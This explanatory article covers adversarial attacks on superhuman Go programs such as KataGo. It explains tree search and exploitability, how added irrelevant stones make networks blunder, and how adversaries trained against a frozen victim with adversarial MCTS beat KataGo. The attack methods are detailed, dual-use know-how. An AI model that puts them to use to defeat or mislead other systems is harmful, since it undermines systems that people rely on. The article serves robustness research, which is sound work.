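# Adversarial attacks on game-playing AI with tree search, and whether people can recognise its errors

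## How does a game-playing AI with search choose a move, and what counts as an attack on it?

An adversarial attack on a game-playing program is an attempt to make it blunder. The attacker may alter a position in a way that should make no difference, or may play in a style that exploits one of the program's weaknesses. Most of the research concerns the board game Go. The usual target is KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human. David Wu introduced it in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), and it follows the design of AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017. Programs of this type combine a neural network, which evaluates a position in a single pass, with tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations before the program chooses a move. In principle, the search can correct the network's errors. Researchers who attack these programs want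 to know how often it fails to do so, and whether a person looking at the board could recognise the resulting mistake.

### The rules of Go that matter here

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and removes its stones from the board. A large group can be captured in one move, so a player who misjudges its safety can lose a game they seemed to be winning. No move may recreate an earlier board position.

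A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Go has several scoring systems. Under area scoring, according to teaching notes from the University of Alberta, a player's score is the number of her stones plus the number of empty points that reach only her colour. Those surrounded points are her territory. Japanese rules count territory plus prisoners, according to the British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules*. White also receives bonus points, called komi, for moving second.

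Human Go players usually stop before capturing every dead stone, agree which stones are dead, and remove them before counting. If they disagree, the Chinese rules on the Go server KGS have them resume play to settle the matter, as KGS's *Supported Rule Sets* explains. Computers mostly use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count every stone left on the board at the end and don't let players remove dead stones by agreement. If a dead enemy stone remains inside a player's territory, the empty points around it don't count for that player, because they connect to stones of both colours. A program that passes too early can therefore lose a game that human players would have scored as its win.

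KataGo's training rules, Wu's variant of Tromp-Taylor, reduce this problem slightly because a player does not have to capture stones inside pass-alive territory. The published rules of KataGo (2021) define a group as pass-alive if no number of consecutive enemy moves could capture it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), the main study of attacks on KataGo, used Wu's variant for all its games. The problem remains because a lot of territory that a human would call secure is not pass-alive.

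The difference affects what people call an exploit. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an opponent to beat their own copy of AlphaZero at Go. It learned to win very reliably, but by exploiting how the copy handled the end of the game. They conceded that human players would have removed the dead stones and given AlphaZero the win.

### The network and how it learns

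AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces a vector of move probabilities, **p**, and a single number, v (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The part that produces **p**, the policy network, gives each legal move a probability of being the right one, called the move's prior. The part that produces v, the value network, estimates the chance of winning from the position. KataGo also combines the two in one network, with a shared trunk and separate branches for policy and value. Its input includes the recent moves as well as the stones, so two identical boards with different histories can receive different evaluations.

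The training data come from self-play. The network starts with random weights and the program plays both sides of a game, choosing every move by tree search. When the game ends, the rules give a result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. For each position the program has also stored π, the share of the search that went to each move. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

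(z − v)² − π · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value towards the actual result, the second pulls the priors towards the moves the search preferred, and the third discourages large weights. The updated network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats. This works because the network normally plays better with search than alone, so it improves by imitating the search, and the next search then starts from better priors.

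AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's specialised processors generating games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, credits it with first showing that a program could be both general and strong. KataGo needed much less hardware. Its original run produced 4.2 million games in 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors. It needed less partly because it trained on extra targets, such as which player finally owns each point of the board, so the network could learn from where it went wrong as well as from the loss itself.

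The risk of self-play is that the program trains mostly on positions that its own moves produce. To reduce this risk, Wu mixed random noise into the move priors at the current position during training searches, with a weight of one quarter, so that the program would sometimes try moves it would otherwise skip. He also forced a minimum number of visits to each move that the search had tried at least once, because he had noticed that a good move could be dropped after one poor first evaluation. Both measures weakened play, and he switched them off in the quicker searches that he did not use to train the policy.

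### One visit of the search

KataGo and AlphaZero both use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The search builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are legal moves, adding one position at a time. Each addition is called a visit, though some papers call it a simulation or playout. A program's search budget is the number of visits it may use per move.

A visit starts at the root. The search computes a score for each legal move, follows the move with the highest score, and does the same at the next position, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. It adds this position and runs the network on it once, which yields a value and a set of priors for the moves from there. Finally it goes back along the path to the root and updates the visit count and the average value of every position on the way. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, the score of a move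 is

average value of the move + α × prior × √(parent's visits − 1) / (1 + the move's visits)

The average value is the mean of the network's evaluations of all the positions the search has examined so far below that move. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus, weighted by a constant α (Wu used 1.1). The term under the square root is the parent's visit count minus one, because the parent's first visit only added the parent itself to the tree and did not continue to any of its children.

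All values are from the point of view of the player to move at the root, so when it is the opponent's turn, the search subtracts the bonus and picks the move with the lowest score. The priors at those positions come from the same policy network, so the program plans against an opponent who plays roughly as it would. That assumption is sound in self-play but questionable against someone who is trying to confuse the program.

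A move the search has not yet tried has no average value, so KataGo gives it the parent position's average minus 0.2 × √(total prior probability of the moves already tried). If the moves already tried have a total prior probability of 81 per cent, an untried move starts 0.18 below the parent's average.

The bonus makes the prior very influential. If all moves had the same average value, the search would always choose the move with the largest ratio of prior to one plus its visit count. This would even out the ratios, so the visits would end up roughly proportional to the priors, as Wu remarks. Only differences in value can change this pattern, and the search can estimate a move's value only by visiting it, so a good move with a tiny prior may go unexamined for a whole search.

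The same selectivity makes these programs efficient. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, yet beat Stockfish in a 100-game match without losing a game.

When the search budget runs out, the program chooses a move by visit count. Each move at the root gets a probability proportional to its visits raised to the power 1/τ. With τ = 1, the program samples in proportion to the visits, and as τ approaches zero, it plays the most visited move. Average value does not directly affect this choice. That is usually harmless because the search sends most of its visits to moves with high values, but what it discovers late may not change the choice. Timbers and colleagues describe a position in which their AlphaZero copy made a losing pass. The value network had rated the pass as a certain win. Further search lowered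 the estimate to 0.23, where 1 is a win, but the pass had already collected so many visits that the program still played it.

With a budget of one visit, the tree contains only the current position, and the move comes directly from the policy network. Papers describe this setting as "no search" or as attacking the network alone.

### How much strength the search adds

Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of KataGo's strongest network of 2022 on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead corresponds to winning about ten games in eleven. The top-rated human was then rated 3845.

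| Visits per move | Estimated Elo | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | about 2738 | weak professional |
| 8 | about 3063 | within the world's top 500 |
| 128 | no figure given | superhuman from about here |
| 512 | about 4500 | over 600 points above the top human |

Strength grows roughly with the logarithm of the visit count, so each doubling of visits adds a similar number of points. In tests, this held for both weak and strong networks.

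These numbers are somewhat uncertain because they come from a chain of comparisons. It begins with Facebook's ELF OpenGo, which at 80,000 visits per move won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. Wang and colleagues assumed that it would beat the best human at least 90 per cent of the time, although they note that a 20–0 record only supports a win rate above about 83 per cent. They then linked ELF OpenGo to the 2022 KataGo network through an older KataGo network. In 3,200 games, the 2022 network without search beat the older network with 1,600 visits 27 times. They also extrapolated the older network's strength from 1,600 visits to 80,000. As a separate check, they looked at KGS, where bots running a slightly earlier KataGo network without search ranked among Europe's top 100 players. This fits the lowest figure in the table reasonably well.

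The whole chain assumes transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Without that assumption, we could infer little about results against people from results against ELF OpenGo. The assumption seems roughly right among ordinary strong players, but it fails badly for the opponents that Wang and colleagues trained, which beat KataGo and lose to amateurs. An Elo rating describes how a program does against players who are trying to play good Go, which an attacker may not be doing.

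### Two kinds of attack

An attacker who can edit the board looks for adversarial states. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, create them by adding one or two stones to a position from a game record. The added stones must be irrelevant, meaning that the same player is to move and has practically the same winning chances. The program under attack, the victim, must also handle the original position properly and the altered one badly.

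Lan and colleagues use two judges, an examiner and a verifier. The examiner is a strong program with a large search budget (KataGo with 800 visits in their Go experiments), which checks whether the winning chances have changed and whether the victim's move is a game-losing mistake. This test alone would include every subtle error that a stronger player can find in a weaker one's moves. They therefore also require that the verifier, who is much weaker than the victim and typically a human amateur, can confirm that the added stones are meaningless and that the victim's reply is wrong. Qualifying states are harder to find when the verifier is weaker.

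This attacker has great power over the position because he can place stones for both colours at any point in the game. He needs only modest access to the victim, since he submits altered positions and reads the outputs without seeing the weights.

Wang and colleagues object that the setting is unrealistic. The network's input includes the move history, and the history of an altered position can imply that the victim has just chosen a pointless move. Anyone who could dictate the opponent's moves would also have simpler ways to win, such as making it resign. The objection seems right about threats in actual play, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic way of steering a program into the states they find. They instead propose adversarial states as a test of whether a program can make a decent move from any legal position, as a human player can.

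An adversarial policy has to reach the bad position by legal play. The idea comes from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, who worked with simulated robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line while a blocker tries to stop it. They kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker only to beat it. The new blocker fell to the ground, never stood up, and won 86 per cent of the time, against 47 per cent for a normally trained blocker. To see why, they replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a constant. The runner then beat the fallen blocker 99 per cent of the time, although the same change made it worse against the normal blocker. The new blocker had been winning almost entirely by affecting what the runner observed, rather than by blocking it.

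Holding the victim fixed makes the attacker's task much simpler. A victim that no longer learns is part of the attacker's environment, like the rules of the game. The attacker then has a single-player problem, which it can approach with ordinary reinforcement learning. The assumption is also realistic, because developers commonly train a model, validate it and deploy it with frozen weights.

Studies differ in how much access they give the attacker. Gleave and colleagues allowed black-box access, in which the adversary could play against the victim as often as it liked and observe its actions. Wang and colleagues allowed gray-box access, in which the attacker can run the victim's network on any position and read its outputs, but cannot inspect the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has at least this much access. Wang and colleagues also tested transfer, in which an attacker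 trains against one program and then plays another that it could not query. Transfer requires the least access to the target, and it is the relevant case for a system whose owner keeps it private.

An attack must also differ from ordinary progress in computer Go, since someone could beat KataGo by training a better Go player or by searching deeper. Wang and colleagues exclude such cases by tracking how much computation the adversary needs and by checking whether it beats the victim but loses to an ordinary player whom the victim beats. Their best-known adversary wins by capturing a ring-shaped group that KataGo fails to defend, but it loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats.

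### Exploitability

Game theory has an exact measure of how badly a fixed player can fare. The best response to a player is the opponent that does as well as possible against that player in particular. Timbers and colleagues compare two results: the value of the game, v*, which is what a player secures under perfect play by both sides, and what the fixed player actually gets against its best response. The shortfall is

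δ = v* − v(player, best response)

Exploitability is the average of δ over the two seats, Black and White in Go. A perfect player has an exploitability of zero. In a zero-sum game one side's gain is the other's loss, so the two values of v* cancel in the sum, leaving the average payoff of the best response across both seats. One can therefore compute exploitability without knowing what perfect play looks like.

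Finding an exact best response requires a pass through the entire game tree. That is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em poker, which has roughly 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible for Go, which has around 10¹⁷⁰.

A trained adversary cannot do better than the best response, so its success gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, an adversary that wins a share w of its games, playing Black and White equally often, has an average payoff of 2w − 1. The victim's exploitability is therefore at least 2w − 1. For example, a win rate of 75 per cent means an exploitability of at least 0.5, out of a maximum of 1. A win rate below one half gives a negative bound, which adds no information because exploitability is never negative.

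The tightness of the bound depends on how well the adversary learned. In Leduc poker, a toy game small enough for exact calculation, Timbers and colleagues' neural-network method recovered 86 per cent of the true figure against a player who moved at random. In chess, the method beat an early version of their AlphaZero copy but failed completely against later ones. They did not conclude that the later versions were safe, because they suspected that the adversary, which began with random play and never won a game, had nothing to learn from.

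Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an unexploitable way of playing, which gives some reason to hope that self-play leads to low exploitability. No such proof covers KataGo's training, and Wang and colleagues assume that a program for a game as complex as Go has weak spots. They wanted to learn how hard those are to find, which exploitability alone does not measure. Timbers and colleagues give the example of a strong chess program with a single losing line and a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, and only the effort of finding the exploit distinguishes them. It therefore makes sense to read every win rate against KataGo together with the amount of training used to achieve it.

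## Can a few irrelevant stones make a search player blunder?

Lan and colleagues find adversarial states without training anything. They take the record of a finished Go game and try adding stones at each stage.

One of their positions comes from a game that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, played against itself. (Go players name a point by its column, A to T without I, and its row, counted from the bottom.) Playing Black with 50 visits, KataGo chooses E1, on the bottom edge, which kills a group of white stones. The attack then adds one stone at B19, on the opposite edge, and another at P1, ten columns to the right of E1. Neither stone changes the best move or the winning chances, but KataGo now plays E11, which saves four black stones and gives up the much larger gain from E1. Even an amateur can tell that this is wrong. The search didn't correct the mistake because the policy network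 gave E1 a very small prior in the altered position, and 50 visits were not enough for the search to find that E1 was good.

Researchers already knew that Go programs misplay some ordinary positions. Lan and colleagues mention ladders, which are capturing sequences that run diagonally across the board, and problems that a program solves only after millions of visits. Here the program handles the original position properly, so the added stones must cause the error.

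### Which stones count as irrelevant

Someone attacking an image classifier can change every pixel so slightly that nobody notices. In Go, every extra stone is visible and might change who is winning. Attackers face a similar problem with text and solve it by swapping words for synonyms ("terrible acting" becomes "awful acting"), but Go has no dictionary of equivalent positions. People can't simply say which positions are equivalent either, because the programs are better than they are at evaluating most positions.

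Lan and colleagues allow at most two extra moves. They need to check automatically that the altered position is equivalent to the original and that the victim errs only in the altered one, because no human could check hundreds of thousands of candidates. The algorithm therefore runs without the human verifier and relies on the examiner and on numerical tests that should leave mostly positions a person can judge.

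The attack appends two moves to the game record and never shifts or removes a stone. In the one-stone version, one of these moves is a pass, so the board gains a single stone and the same player is still to move. In the two-stone version, the board gains one black and one white stone.

Let V(s) be the examiner's estimate of the winning chances of the player to move in the original position s, and let s′ be the altered position. The two positions are equivalent if

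|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1

This test alone would accept two valuable stones whose effects happen to cancel out, and an amateur would have to assess the whole board to see this. Each added stone must therefore also be "meaningless" by itself, that is, worth no more than a pass. To test this, the examiner plays the stone, skips the opponent's turn, and compares the winning chances with V(s). If they differ by at most 0.1, the stone is meaningless. A person can then check the two stones separately.

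In Go, the attack is further restricted to settled territory. KataGo's network estimates who will own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 (White) to +1 (Black), and the attack only uses points with an estimate above 0.8 or below −0.8. Playing there usually wastes a turn, and people can recognise this quickly.

"Meaningless" here refers to winning chances, not points. In one published example, an added white stone captures a black one, yet it counts as meaningless because White's small gain doesn't affect the winner. The tolerance of 0.1 also allows small real changes in the winning chances. The definition is therefore looser than the ordinary meaning of the word, but the changes it allows are far too small to explain a swing of 50 or 70 percentage points in the victim's evaluation.

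The examiner can be wrong too. If the victim is also KataGo, the same misleading priors may affect both. To reduce this risk, the examiner receives a hint. It takes a\*, the best move it found in the original position, plays it in the altered position, and evaluates the result. Its estimate for the altered position then becomes

max( V(s′), 1 − V(s′ after a\*) )

The second term has "1 −" because the opponent is to move after a\*. The hint makes the examiner consider a move that its own search might have neglected, as KataGo's search neglected E1. The victim doesn't get this hint, so KataGo can be used to identify its own mistakes.

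### What counts as a blunder

A value attack targets the victim's estimate of who is winning. If v is the victim's estimate, the attack succeeds when

|v(s) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15 and |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ η

Together, the two parts require the victim to be roughly right about the original position but badly wrong about the altered one. Lan and colleagues mostly set η to 0.5 or 0.7. At 0.5, the victim and the examiner already disagree about which player is ahead.

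A policy attack targets the victim's move. This needs more care, because a position often has several good moves, and switching from one to another is no mistake. Suppose the victim plays a in the original position and a′ in the altered one, and let Q be the examiner's estimate of the winning chances after a given move. The attack succeeds when all four of these hold:

- a is good in the original: |Q(s, a) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15
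- a′ is a blunder in the altered position: |Q(s′, a′) − V(s′)| ≥ η
- a is still good in the altered position: |Q(s′, a) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1 (the published pseudocode has 0.15)
- a′ would have been a blunder in the original as well: |Q(s, a′) − V(s)| ≥ η

The last two conditions are meant to help the human verifier. An amateur might not see that E11 loses, but can compare it with E1 and see which move matters more. The two conditions also exclude cases where the added stones changed which move is best.

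An attack on a game counts as successful if it finds even one adversarial state in that game, since a single mistake can be enough to lose. The success rates below are therefore percentages of games attacked successfully, and do not measure how often a randomly placed stone would cause a blunder.

### Searching a whole game

Checking everything would be very slow. A game has about 300 positions with an average of 150 legal moves each, and the examiner uses at least 800 visits per evaluation, so finding the meaningless moves alone would take about 36 million visits. Even after the attack drops the meaningful moves and the positions where the examiner's network disagrees with its own search, an average game leaves about 600,000 altered positions to test, which would take another 480 million visits.

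The first way to reduce the computation is to work backwards from the end of the game. A stone that would gain something at move 200 would probably have gained something at move 199 too, because the area it takes was probably still open then. Lan and colleagues prove this under some assumptions. They consider a black stone that improves Black's chances at move 200 and add it one move earlier instead. If the move actually played in the game is still the best one, playing it leads to the same board as adding the stone at move 200. The position therefore has the same value, so the stone also helped Black at move 199.

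The proof assumes that the order of moves doesn't affect the board, that the move played in the game was the best with or without the extra stone, and that an extra stone never hurts its owner. Captures can violate the first assumption and ordinary mistakes can violate the second, so the result is a good guess but not guaranteed. The algorithm therefore carries the list of meaningful moves back to the previous position, checks each entry with a quick evaluation, and runs the full examiner only where that evaluation conflicts with the list.

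The second saving is a cheap test that uses the triangle inequality. In a successful value attack, the victim's estimate for the altered position is at least η away from the examiner's, and the examiner's estimates for the two positions are at most 0.1 apart. It follows that

|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ |v(s′) − V(s′)| − |V(s) − V(s′)| ≥ η − 0.1

With η = 0.5, the victim's estimate for the altered position must differ by at least 0.4 from V(s), the examiner's estimate for the original. The examiner has already computed V(s), so this test only requires running the victim on the altered position. It eliminates over 99 per cent of the candidates, but can't eliminate a genuine adversarial state because every such state satisfies the inequality. The full examiner then checks the remaining candidates.

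For policy attacks, the quick test checks whether the victim's new move would already have been a blunder in the original position. The algorithm also skips positions where the player to move has winning chances below η, since no move could reduce them by η.

The attack is usually more than 100 times faster than brute force. Against KataGo's value network with η = 0.5, it needed an average of 6,152 evaluations by the victim and 68 by the examiner. Against KataGo's policy network with η = 0.7, it needed about 232,000 by the victim and 707 by the examiner. The high victim count for the policy network shows that very few irrelevant stones make it blunder, so finding them takes a systematic search.

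### Results on networks without search

The main experiment tested four open-source programs of the AlphaZero type: KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI. KataGo is by far the strongest and beats Leela Zero in more than 99 per cent of games when both use 800 visits. The 99 games came from AlphaGo Zero's self-play (19 games), AlphaGo Zero's games against another DeepMind program, AlphaGo Master, Master's games against human champions, and the finals of two professional tournaments, the LG Cup and the Asian TV Cup (20 games each).

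The table gives the percentage of games in which the attack found an adversarial state, first with one stone and then with up to two.

| Victim (no search) | Value, η = 0.5 | Value, η = 0.7 | Policy, η = 0.5 | Policy, η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 99 / 100 | 86 / 94 | 70 / 92 | 55 / 82 |
| Leela Zero | 90 / 98 | 70 / 84 | 92 / 97 | 75 / 93 |
| ELF OpenGo | 92 / 100 | 65 / 87 | 93 / 97 | 77 / 88 |
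| CGI | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 87 / 96 | 75 / 89 |

In an extreme test on KataGo with η = 0.9, where an attack succeeds only if the victim is almost completely wrong, two stones were enough in 62 per cent of games for the value attack and 48 per cent for the policy attack. Search makes it harder for the attack to succeed, but at 50 visits the attack still worked in more than half of the self-play games.

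A stronger program is not always harder to attack. KataGo's policy network was the most robust of the four, and the ranking for policy attacks roughly follows playing strength, but KataGo's value network was easier to attack than those of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Lan and colleagues don't explain why. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the examiner is KataGo. A mistake doesn't count if the examiner makes it too, which should happen most often when the victim is also KataGo. This bias would make KataGo look more robust than it is, so it can't explain the value network's weak result.

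The territory restriction lowers the attack's success rate. With it, two-stone policy attacks on KataGo at η = 0.7 succeeded in 80 to 100 per cent of games, depending on which of four collections the games came from. Without it, they succeeded in every game in all four collections, though the examiner had to check several times as many candidates.

The source of the games made only a modest difference. Amateur games from the Fox server were about as easy to attack as most of the others. Averaged over the four programs, two-stone attacks on them at η = 0.7 had success rates of 94 per cent for value and 87 per cent for policy. The lowest rates, 81 and 80 per cent, came from AlphaGo Master's games against human champions, all of which Master had won. Lan and colleagues suspected that one-sided games are harder to attack because the winner is obvious and a single bad move rarely changes the result.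 They tested this with games between KataGo at 800 visits and a smaller KataGo network with various search budgets. When the smaller network had only 5 visits, the one-stone policy attack failed in all 20 games. As the smaller network's budget grew and the games became closer, all the success rates rose. This fits their explanation and means that a program's apparent robustness depends partly on how close the test games were.

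Lan and colleagues also tested the attack on a second game, NoGo, which uses Go stones but forbids captures. A player with no legal move loses. NoGo has no human experts, so the verifier was a traditional MCTS program with 1,000 visits, which evaluates positions by playing them out to the end instead of using a neural network. The victim was the network of an AlphaZero-type program, without search, and the examiner was the same program with 800 visits. The victim had won all 1,000 of its games against the verifier. In 10 of 20 self-play games, the attack still found a policy blunder that the verifier could confirm.

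The sample was small and the board was only 9 by 9. The test is still useful because the verifier has no network, so it can't share the victim's learned errors. It also shows that a player who never beats a program can be right about particular positions where the program is wrong.

### How much of the effect comes from the move history?

Wang and colleagues objected partly because the altered record implies that the victim made a pointless move. If this false history causes the blunders, we learn little from the attack about how KataGo evaluates the stones on the board.

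The experiments partly support this suspicion. From their examples, Lan and colleagues concluded that policy attacks often succeed because the networks rely too much on the last move. In the position described above, White's last real move was at E3, close to the white group that Black should kill. The two added stones push that move back in the record. If the network is given E3 as the last real move, it picks E1 without any search.

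A contributor to a computer-chess forum thread, *Trying to understand AlphaZero and LC0*, gives a plausible explanation for this reliance, using a toy example. A player stands on a row of tiles with a lever at each end, and only one lever is worth pulling. The player's current tile alone doesn't reveal which way to go. But if a strong search program has just stepped left, its search probably reached the levers and found that the left one was worth pulling. A policy network that sees recent moves will therefore learn to continue in the same direction. This habit is useful in self-play, where the history carries information from earlier searches, but it can mislead the network when someone inserts pointless moves into the record.

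The effect also appears in chess. Cooke (2018), in *How Leela uses history planes*, ran Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, on the same board position with and without the move history. Without the history, the program advanced a pawn and allowed a pin that lost its queen, despite searching about 2,000 positions. With the history, it found the pin and castled. The test covered only one position and used an early network. KataGo's sample configuration file, *gtp example*, includes an analysis option for this problem, which tries to limit the influence of "bad or bogus move sequences" on the program's move predictions.

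Lan and colleagues tried a simple fix. They give the network the position twice, once with the true history and once with the last two moves placed before the two that preceded them, so that a different move comes last. The program then averages the two sets of move probabilities:

robust policy = ( p(move | original order) + p(move | changed order) ) / 2

This defence works only if the changed order is legal. On the 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games with η = 0.5, it reduced the success rate of one-stone policy attacks on KataGo's network from 84 to 58 per cent, and of two-stone attacks from 100 to 89 per cent. Two passes through the network thus gave more protection than 25 visits of search.

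The one-stone attack succeeded in 11 games instead of 16, and the two-stone attack in 17 instead of 19. The history accounts for some of the blunders, but the experiment can't show how many, because half of the averaged policy still comes from the misleading order and the added stones remain among the recent moves even in the changed order. A cleaner test would hide the history altogether.

Wang and colleagues consider strange positions useful for finding blind spots, and they built one by hand. Black has several separate columns of stones and can surround a large white group by connecting them. Whenever White plays between two columns, Black only has to connect them, and otherwise Black connects any other pair. A human can do this easily, but KataGo lost 40 per cent of its games as Black against a copy of itself. They suspect that KataGo struggles because it must respond correctly every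 time over a long sequence, and one lapse loses the game. KataGo can therefore blunder in unfamiliar positions even without added stones or a pointless last move, although one constructed board can't show how common such failures are.

### Later attacks of this kind

The stone-adding attack seems to have no direct successor against newer Go programs. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025), which studies single-player problems that change after training, calls the attack's way of altering positions domain-specific. The territory rule is domain-specific, but the NoGo test did not use it. The rest of the method needs only a strong examiner and a way to skip a turn. It suits games in which players add pieces to the board, and would need a different kind of alteration in chess.

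Chess researchers have mostly used symmetry instead. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applied this idea to Leela Chess Zero, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) applied it to six large language models. In one test, the language models evaluated 500 positions without pawns before and after the board was rotated 180 degrees, which should make no difference. For every model, the two evaluations were within 300 centipawns (the value of three pawns) of each other in at most 10.6 per cent of positions. Many of the failures were refusals to evaluate the rotated position, usually because the model wrongly considered it illegal. These models are much weaker judges of chess than Leela and don't use tree search, so we can learn little from their errors about what search can correct.

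*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) attacks models that predict the next move from a list of earlier ones. The attacker plays only legal moves, which avoids the objection about impossible histories, and one version picks the move most likely to make the model reply illegally. However, a program like KataGo considers only legal moves, so it can't make this error.

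An appendix to *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) presents computer-generated positions that are "adversarial to chess engines" in that Stockfish often needs a long search to solve them. They are closer to the hard Go problems that programs solve only after millions of visits than to adversarial states, because there is no nearly identical position that the engine handles well. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which trained multi-agent policies fail. Like the attack on Go positions, it needs neither gradients nor a trained opponent, and it can be applied to more than one type of program.

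The closest recent attack on a system that plans ahead is outside board games. In *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026), an agent uses a learned model to plan how to push a block towards a target shown in an image. Imperceptible changes to this goal image cut the agent's success rate from 87.0 to 21.3 per cent over 300 episodes. At that strength, the block ended up closer to the attacker's false target than to the real one in 65 per cent of episodes. More careful planning would not have helped, because the planner was working towards the wrong goal. A Go program under attack still has the right goal, so a longer search can in principle find the right move.

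## How does a weak opponent learn to beat a superhuman Go AI?

An opponent can change the position only by playing legal moves, and KataGo chooses its own replies. To make KataGo blunder, the opponent must therefore steer the game into a position that KataGo misplays. Wang and colleagues trained two programs to do this. One gets KataGo to pass while KataGo is behind on the score, and the other captures a huge ring of stones that KataGo could easily have saved. Both programs play so badly by ordinary standards that a novice can beat them.

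### Earlier attempts

The method grew out of the robot experiments. Gleave and colleagues rewarded each adversary only at the end of a game and trained it for 20 million time steps, whereas the victims had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion. To test whether any unfamiliar opponent could beat these victims, the researchers also tried one that moved at random and one that did not move at all. In the runner-and-blocker game, each won less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the trained adversary, so unfamiliarity alone was not enough. In a penalty shootout, however, the same two opponents won up to half the time.

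The attack worked less well when falling over meant losing. In simulated sumo, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the arena. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of its games while trying to tackle it, but against the other two victims the adversary did worse than a normally trained opponent. The simulated robots were also far below human skill, and a slightly wrong movement could topple them. To make a comparable mistake, a Go program has to choose an entirely wrong point on the board, so it was unclear whether the idea would work in Go.

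Timbers and colleagues trained a Go opponent against two copies of AlphaZero, which used 800 visits per move and differed in how their value networks had learned. The opponent won roughly 20 per cent of its games against one copy and 40 per cent against the other. The copy that lost less often to the opponent was the weaker player, winning only 23 per cent of its games against the other copy, but Timbers and colleagues concluded that it was less exploitable. That conclusion is shaky, because an opponent that wins fewer than half its games gives no useful lower bound on exploitability.

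Their next experiment showed how far such figures can fall short. They trained the opponent against AlphaZero with one visit, then with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800 visits, which raised its win rate to around 90 per cent. Wang and colleagues, comparing this result with their own, put the win rate at 90 per cent against AlphaZero without search and 65 per cent at 800 visits. By the formula given earlier, 65 per cent means an exploitability of at least 0.3.

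It remained unclear whether the copy of AlphaZero was superhuman. It had never played KataGo or a human, so Wang and colleagues could only estimate its strength at 800 visits through chains of other programs. Their estimates range from about the world's top 300 to slightly better than the best human. The trained opponent's wins also depended on how dead stones were scored. Attacking KataGo resolved the doubt about strength, because KataGo with search is well beyond human level, but the first attack that Wang and colleagues found again raised the doubt about scoring dead stones.

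### Training against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues adapted KataGo's training method by replacing self-play with games between the adversary and a copy of KataGo. They call this victim-play. The copy chooses its moves as usual but doesn't learn from the games.

The adversary's network then trains as it would in self-play, but only on positions where it was the adversary's turn. Wang and colleagues discard KataGo's turns because training on them would teach the network to imitate KataGo rather than exploit it.

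The adversary also needs a search that predicts what KataGo would play. Ordinary MCTS predicts the opponent's replies with the searching program's own network. Suppose a trap works only if KataGo overlooks it, and KataGo's policy network gives the saving move a probability of 5 per cent. If the adversary's own network would find that move, an ordinary search will predict that KataGo plays it too, and will reject the trap.

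Wang and colleagues call their solution adversarial MCTS, or A-MCTS. Its basic version, A-MCTS-S (the S stands for "sample"), adds a position to the tree as follows:

1. When it is the adversary's turn, the search scores the moves by average value plus exploration bonus, as ordinary MCTS does, and follows the best one.
2. When it is KataGo's turn, the search runs KataGo's policy network on the position and draws a move at random from the resulting probabilities. In the example, it would follow a line in which the trap works 19 times out of 20.
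3. When the search reaches a new position, it adds that position to the tree and updates the averages on the way back to the root.

The averages and visit counts leave out positions where KataGo is to move, unless the game has ended there. This is presumably because the adversary's network has never trained on KataGo's turns, so its evaluations of them would be unreliable.

A-MCTS-S needs only gray-box access. It models KataGo perfectly when KataGo plays without search, except for a small refinement in which KataGo averages its policy over rotated and reflected boards. When KataGo searches, the model underestimates its strength.

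The recursive version, A-MCTS-R, corrects this by running KataGo's whole search again at each of KataGo's turns in the tree. This takes a great deal of computation. If the adversary uses 600 visits and KataGo uses 4,096, choosing a single move can take about 2.5 million visits of simulated search. The prediction can still be wrong, because KataGo's search is partly random. But better prediction can greatly improve the adversary's results. In one test against KataGo with 8 visits, the same adversary won 15 per cent of its games with A-MCTS-S and 88 per cent with A-MCTS-R.

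Wang and colleagues trained the adversary with A-MCTS-S throughout because it needs less compute, even in the stages where KataGo searched heavily. In those stages, the adversary's look-ahead modelled KataGo inaccurately, but its actual opponent in the training games was KataGo with search. When KataGo's search helped it avoid a trap, the adversary lost, and its value network could learn from the loss.

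### From random play to a superhuman victim

The adversary's network starts with random weights. Copying KataGo's weights would have required more access than the attacker has, and might have produced another strong Go player instead of an exploiter. But a network with random weights almost always loses to a strong opponent, so it has little to learn from. Timbers and colleagues suspected that this was what had gone wrong in their chess experiments.

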